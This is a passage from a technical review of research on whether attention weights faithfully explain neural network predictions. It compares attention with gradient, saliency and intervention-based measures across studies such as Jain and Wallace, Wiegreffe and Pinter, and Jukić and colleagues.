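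The high correlations for the averaging encoder are less impressive than they look. In that network, a word affects only its own vector, so with fixed weights its gradient score is

score of word t = αₜ · |rₜ|

where αₜ is the attention weight and rₜ depends on the word's vector and the output layer. The attention weight is therefore a factor in the score it is supposed to match, which would produce a positive tau even if the attention layer had no tendency to favour important words. In the BiLSTM, changing one word changes the vectors at all positions. The score becomes |α₁r₁ₜ + α₂r₂ₜ + … + αₙrₙₜ|, and the word's own weight appears in only one of the n terms.

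A similar problem affects one of Jain and Wallace's replies to the objection that irrelevant words lowered their correlations. They point out that attention correlated more strongly with leave-one-out scores in the averaging encoder than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

But when someone removes word t from the averaging encoder's input, the attention layer shares out its weight among the other words in proportion to their own weights. The mixture c then moves by

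αₜ/(1 − αₜ) · (c − hₜ)

where hₜ is the word's vector. The attention weight is again built into the score, and it helps to put even irrelevant words in the expected order. A high tau in this network therefore can't show that irrelevant words do no harm in the BiLSTM. Their other reply, that gradients and leave-one-out scores agree well with each other, doesn't depend on the averaging encoder.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

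Jain and Wallace also shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text 100 times, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and recorded the median change in the output. In many cases the change was small even when one word had most of the attention. For the review with the large weight on "waste", the predicted probability of a positive verdict was 0.01, and shuffling changed it by a median of only 0.006.

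Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones but leave the prediction almost unchanged. For text classification, they allowed the output to change by at most 0.01. They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and at most 0.69. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to this maximum. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to words such as "was", and the prediction stayed essentially the same. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the verdict, so highlighting either one is misleading.

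The hospital notes were an exception. When the network predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights changed the output, probably because a few words are near-certain signs of the disease. When it predicted no diabetes, very different weights usually gave the same answer.

A limit of 0.01 is lenient when the network is confident. A predicted probability can fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 and stay within the limit, although its log-odds fall from −4.6 to −9.2. Some adversarial weights may therefore have substantially changed the evidence inside the network while barely changing the final probability.

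Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that trained parameters compute the attention weights, so a separate search for each text may find weights that no trained network would produce. Jain and Wallace had also admitted that the adversarial weights might be unlikely under the attention layer itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to imitate the original network's predictions with different attention weights. Even where this succeeded, the adversarial weights did poorly at guiding a simpler classifier. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

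The reply shows that the original weights contain useful information, but it doesn't show that a large weight marks a word the prediction depends on. Kadem and Zheng describe another 2019 study, by Serrano and Smith, that tested this. Removing high-attention words often had little effect, while removing low-attention words sometimes changed the output drastically.

### When the hidden vectors are too similar

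Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, explain why shuffling can have so little effect. Attention takes a weighted average of the vectors from the encoder. Let m be their plain average and dₜ the difference between word t's vector and m. Because the weights sum to one, the mixture is

c = m + α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + αₙdₙ

The weights affect only the part of the mixture that comes from these differences. If all the vectors are nearly the same, the mixture stays close to m for any set of weights.

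Mohankumar and colleagues measure this similarity with conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 in ordinary recurrent networks, and between 0.02 and 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. But it doesn't fully explain low correlations. It was 0.77 for both 20 Newsgroups and a set of tweets about drug reactions, yet Jain and Wallace found a tau of about 0.1 on the first and 0.45 on the second.

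Mohankumar and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on conicity, which made the vectors more distinct. They compared attention with gradients using the Pearson correlation instead of Kendall's tau, which they considered often misleading because the order of the lowest-scoring words adds so much noise. The table gives some of their results.

| Task | Ordinary network | Network with distinct vectors |
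|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI 2) | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 0.58 | 0.51 |

The average relative increase over all 14 tasks was 64.84 per cent, and the median was about 31 per cent. More than half of the average comes from the paraphrase and two-fact tasks, which started from very low correlations. SNLI was the only task where agreement with gradients fell.

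In the first column, attention and gradients had a Pearson correlation of 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups in an ordinary network, while Jain and Wallace reported a tau of about 0.1 on the same dataset. For normally distributed scores, that tau would correspond to a Pearson correlation of only 0.16. The two studies used different recurrent networks and processed the gradients differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But one would expect a large gap in this direction if a few words dominated both lists and the rest were in a nearly random order. The low tau on 20 Newsgroups may therefore be much weaker evidence against attention than it appears.

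Other tests also favoured the networks with distinct vectors. Shuffling the attention weights changed their output more than it changed that of the ordinary networks, and removing the vectors with the highest attention usually reversed their decisions sooner. On Yelp reviews, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent. Accuracy was mostly similar, though it fell from 63.07 to 58.19 per cent on the questions about news articles.

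These results apply only to the retrained networks and don't make an ordinary network's attention weights more faithful. Part of the improvement may also be mechanical, because a network whose vectors stay specific to their words is closer to the averaging encoder, where the attention weight is a factor in the gradient score.

### Disagreement among saliency methods

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, asked whether saliency methods would pass the test that attention had failed. They compared five methods on two networks, a BiLSTM like the one in the 2019 study and DistilBERT, a small transformer. One of the methods was integrated gradients. The other four work as follows:

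- **LIME** fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for many copies of the text with random words masked.

- **DeepLIFT** compares the activations inside the network with those for a reference input and traces the differences back to the words.
- **Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP** estimate SHAP values, the first by a version of integrated gradients and the second by a version of DeepLIFT.

For DistilBERT, attention rollout produced one attention score per word. The table averages the reported tau values for each dataset. The column for saliency methods leaves out the two pairs that share an implementation, such as DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP.

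| Network and dataset | Saliency methods with each other | Attention with saliency methods |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT, film review sentences | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| DistilBERT, question pairs | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| BiLSTM, film review sentences | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| BiLSTM, MNLI | 0.36 | 0.24 |
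| BiLSTM, question pairs | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| BiLSTM, SNLI | 0.22 | 0.27 |

On DistilBERT, individual Kendall tau values range from 0.003 to 0.29 between unrelated saliency methods, and from 0.05 to 0.27 between attention rollout and the saliency methods. On average, rollout agreed with the saliency methods at least as well as they agreed with one another. If a low tau were enough to reject attention as an explanation, it would also be enough to reject the saliency methods.

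With the BiLSTM on film reviews, however, the saliency methods agreed with one another at 0.44 to 0.87, while attention agreed with them at only 0.11 to 0.25. One of these methods, LIME, doesn't use gradients, so similar formulas alone don't explain the agreement. Attention was the exception in this setting, which is close to the one Jain and Wallace studied, so the disagreement on DistilBERT doesn't explain away their result for film reviews.

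Neely and colleagues also object to the test because heat maps can look alike even when tau is almost zero. In one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted the word "technically", but the average tau between them was 0.01. They also doubt that every text has one ideal ranking. If two words together make one sentence contradict another, it is hard to say which word matters more.

They advise researchers to stop using agreement to evaluate attention and instead have people check whether an explanation fits their intuition for the task. That would replace a doubtful test of faithfulness with a test of plausibility, because a person can judge whether "technically" is a sensible word to highlight but not whether the network used it.

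### Whether a different correlation solves the problem

Jukić and colleagues think the test is worth keeping but tau is the wrong measure for it. They compared saliency methods with each other on four datasets and found that the Pearson correlation was consistently higher than tau. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, for example, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients had a tau of 0.28 and a Pearson correlation of 0.60.

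The two measures have different scales, so a higher number doesn't by itself mean better agreement. A tau of 0.28 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of 0.43 under the arcsine formula for normally distributed scores. The table gives the same conversion for the other DeepLIFT and integrated gradients results. The conversion is approximate because saliency scores aren't normally distributed and each tau is an average over many texts.

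| Network and dataset | Tau | Pearson expected from tau | Pearson measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, subjective or objective sentences | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| BiLSTM, film review sentences | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| BiLSTM, question types | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| DistilBERT, subjective or objective sentences | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DistilBERT, film review sentences | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
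| DistilBERT, question types | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DistilBERT, IMDB | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

For two of the BiLSTM datasets, the difference in scale explains almost all of the gap. On IMDB and question types, the gap is larger than scale alone would explain, which suggests that the methods agree more about the high-scoring words than about the rest. This makes sense for IMDB, since long reviews contain many words that hardly matter.

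On DistilBERT, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients still agree poorly when compared using Pearson correlation, with values below 0.3. This is consistent with Neely and colleagues, who also calculated Pearson correlations and report results similar to those for Kendall's tau.

Jukić and colleagues had more success with changing the network. Their best method, tying, penalizes the squared distance between each word's hidden vector and its original embedding, so that the vector stays close to the word it represents. The Pearson correlation, averaged over all pairs of saliency methods, rose from 0.52–0.72 to 0.80–0.93 in the BiLSTM and from 0.28–0.36 to 0.51–0.60 in DistilBERT. Tau also rose on every dataset. The conicity penalty was less reliable and lowered the BiLSTM's Pearson correlation on IMDB from 0.72 to 0.64.

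Tying lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by up to three points. Its success at increasing agreement suggests that much of the disagreement comes from networks mixing information between words, which allows several explanations that look incompatible. However, the experiment didn't include attention weights, so it doesn't show that tying would make attention and saliency agree more. It also measured only agreement, so it can't show that the explanations became more faithful.

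Agreement also depended on how hard the text was. Before tying, Pearson correlations averaged 0.24 to 0.34 for texts the networks learned easily, and 0.36 to 0.50 for ambiguous ones. Jukić and colleagues suggest that an easy text contains so much evidence for the right class that small changes to any one word barely affect the prediction, which leaves gradient-based methods with little to measure. If so, average agreement over a test set will tend to be low when most of the texts are easy for the network, whichever explanations the researcher compares.

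### What agreement can prove

Jukić and colleagues argue that one trained network has only one correct ranking of features for a given decision, so when two methods disagree, at least one must be wrong. This is true only if both methods measure the same quantity. Gradients and gradient times input, for example, ranked the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings were right. Attention weights measure another quantity, which is how much of each vector the network mixes in at one layer.

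Even if there is a single correct set of scores, attention's agreement with a saliency method may be weak evidence that attention is close to those scores. A Pearson correlation is the cosine of an angle. Suppose attention and saliency have a correlation of 0.6 (an angle of 53 degrees), and saliency and the correct scores have a correlation of 0.8 (37 degrees). The angle between attention and the correct scores can then be anything from 16 to 90 degrees, so their correlation can be anything from 0.96 to zero.

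| Attention with saliency | Saliency with correct scores | Possible range for attention with correct scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.62 to 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.00 to 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.52 to 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.81 to 0.91 |

The second row covers the case where attention and saliency agree only because they share an error, such as a preference for the last word of a sentence. The last two rows show why disagreement is hard to interpret without separate evidence about the saliency method. A correlation of 0.1 between attention and saliency rules out very faithful attention weights if the saliency method is fairly accurate, but attention could still be nearly perfect if the method's own correlation with the correct scores is 0.5. On DistilBERT, the saliency methods disagree so much that they can't all be accurate measures of the same thing, and the comparison doesn't show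 which to trust.

There is a related problem when features are interchangeable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider models that someone trains repeatedly on the same task with different random seeds. They prove that no ranking of such features can have all three of these properties:

- **Faithful:** it matches the importance scores of each trained model.
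- **Stable:** it is the same for every trained model.
- **Complete:** it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The proof considers two features that carry almost the same information. One trained model may rely more on the first, and another more on the second. A complete ranking must place one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable must contradict one model's scores. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. They propose averaging the scores over many trained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied.

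The theorem concerns several trained models, but the test of attention compares two methods on one model, so the theorem can't be used to justify disagreement between attention and saliency within a single network. It is still a good reason to take both sets of scores from the same trained network, because even an ideal method could rank the words "awful" and "dreadful" differently after retraining. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing between methods, because "faithful" here only means matching a given importance score, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP values.

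### Tests by intervention

A more direct approach is to change something inside the network and see how the output changes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for understanding language models, calls this the gold standard for finding the parts responsible for a behaviour. Researchers can ablate an internal value, replacing it with zero or an average, or patch it, replacing it with the value the network computes for a different input.

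The main drawback of interventions is the amount of computation they need. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains that they require a separate run of the network for each component. A backward pass scores all the components at once, but gradients can be unreliable at approximating the effects of real changes.

In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) used interventions to check both gradients and attention. An English "it" can become "er", "sie" or "es" in German, depending on the gender of a noun that may be several sentences back. The researchers forced an attention head to put 99 per cent of its attention on a particular word, for example the noun when the model was about to choose the pronoun. They then measured how often the model preferred the correct translation to an incorrect one.

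EuroLLM 1.7B, a small language model, has 384 attention heads. The researchers tested each head on ten kinds of connection between words, which made 3,840 combinations. For each combination, they correlated the change in accuracy with two predictors: the head's average attention to the connected word in the unmodified model, and the gradient of a translation loss with respect to that attention.

| Combinations | Attention: Pearson, Spearman | Gradient: Pearson, Spearman |
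|---|---|---|
| All | 0.05, 0.18 | 0.28, 0.17 |
| Accuracy rose | 0.16, −0.14 | 0.70, 0.53 |
| Accuracy fell or stayed the same | 0.02, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.04 |

Gradients predicted the size of an improvement much better than attention did. The pattern was similar in EuroLLM 9B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the Pearson correlations for improvements were 0.71 to 0.88 for gradients and 0.01 to 0.38 for attention. Across all combinations in EuroLLM 1.7B, however, gradients ranked the effects no better than attention did. Maka and colleagues attribute the losses to a side effect of the intervention. Extra attention to one word has to come from other words, some of which may be important.

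This intervention is also a somewhat unfair test of average attention, because a head that already gives a word 90 per cent of its attention has little room for an increase and may show no improvement even if the connection is essential. To check this, Maka and colleagues took two heads with high attention and varied the amount from 1 to 99 per cent. Accuracy did not rise significantly when attention was set above the heads' usual level, or fall significantly when it was set below. They suspect that other heads do the same job. If so, a large attention weight can correctly describe what a head does but be a poor guide to what the model depends on.

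Gradients also need to be interpreted with caution. When the researchers varied the attention of a few heads, the sum of the gradients over the whole dataset changed steadily in one direction, but the gradients for individual examples rose and fell, and some changed sign. A saliency map explains an individual prediction, so it doesn't benefit from this averaging.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, made a broader change by increasing the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head and layer of four language models. Attention to these words rose by 16 to 24 per cent. The change did not significantly improve GPT-2 or the smaller LLaMA model, and it may have harmed the larger LLaMA model. In the fourth model, OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances and small losses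 at long ones roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such words help through the information in their vectors rather than the amount of attention they receive.

The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. The LLaMA experiments used only two random seeds, and the researchers confirmed the rise in attention only between words five tokens apart. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", which their formula defines by how attention weights decline with distance, so it is unclear how much the experiment reveals about the models' predictions.

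A second experiment by Dangal and Shakya tested whether models could recall a name from earlier in the text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84.0 per cent of trials, and the smaller LLaMA model did so in 58.5 per cent. Attention declined less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so its better recall is what one would expect if attention mattered, although Dangal and Shakya present it as the opposite. Both models' recall improved with distance while their attention fell, which supports their argument better, but the spacing between the facts also changed.

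Interventions need controls just as correlations do. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tests the effect of setting the output of single heads in GPT-2 to zero. Before any ablation, the model scored 99.5 per cent on a copying task and 0.0 per cent on an arithmetic task. No ablation can lower a score of zero, so the arithmetic task can't show that a head matters only for copying. Near 100 per cent, the model may lose a lot of confidence without changing its answer, so accuracy can miss the effect. The limit of 0.01 on changes in probability in the adversarial attention experiment can hide effects in a similar way.

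The study therefore measured log-probabilities, chose the five most influential of the 144 heads on one part of the data, and tested them on another. In a comparison with 1,000 random draws, ablating these five had a larger effect than ablating randomly chosen heads, including heads from the same layers. The ranking of the heads was nearly the same on both parts of the data, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974. But the evidence that these heads were specific to copying was not robust.

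To test a gate in an image network, a researcher could replace it with its average over many images. This keeps the channel and removes only the adjustment for the current image, whereas setting the gate to zero would test the whole channel. If gates focus the network on what matters in each image, accuracy should fall, and it should fall most where the gate was furthest from its average. This test doesn't require choosing a saliency method or choosing between tau and cosine similarity, but Ye and colleagues don't report one like it.
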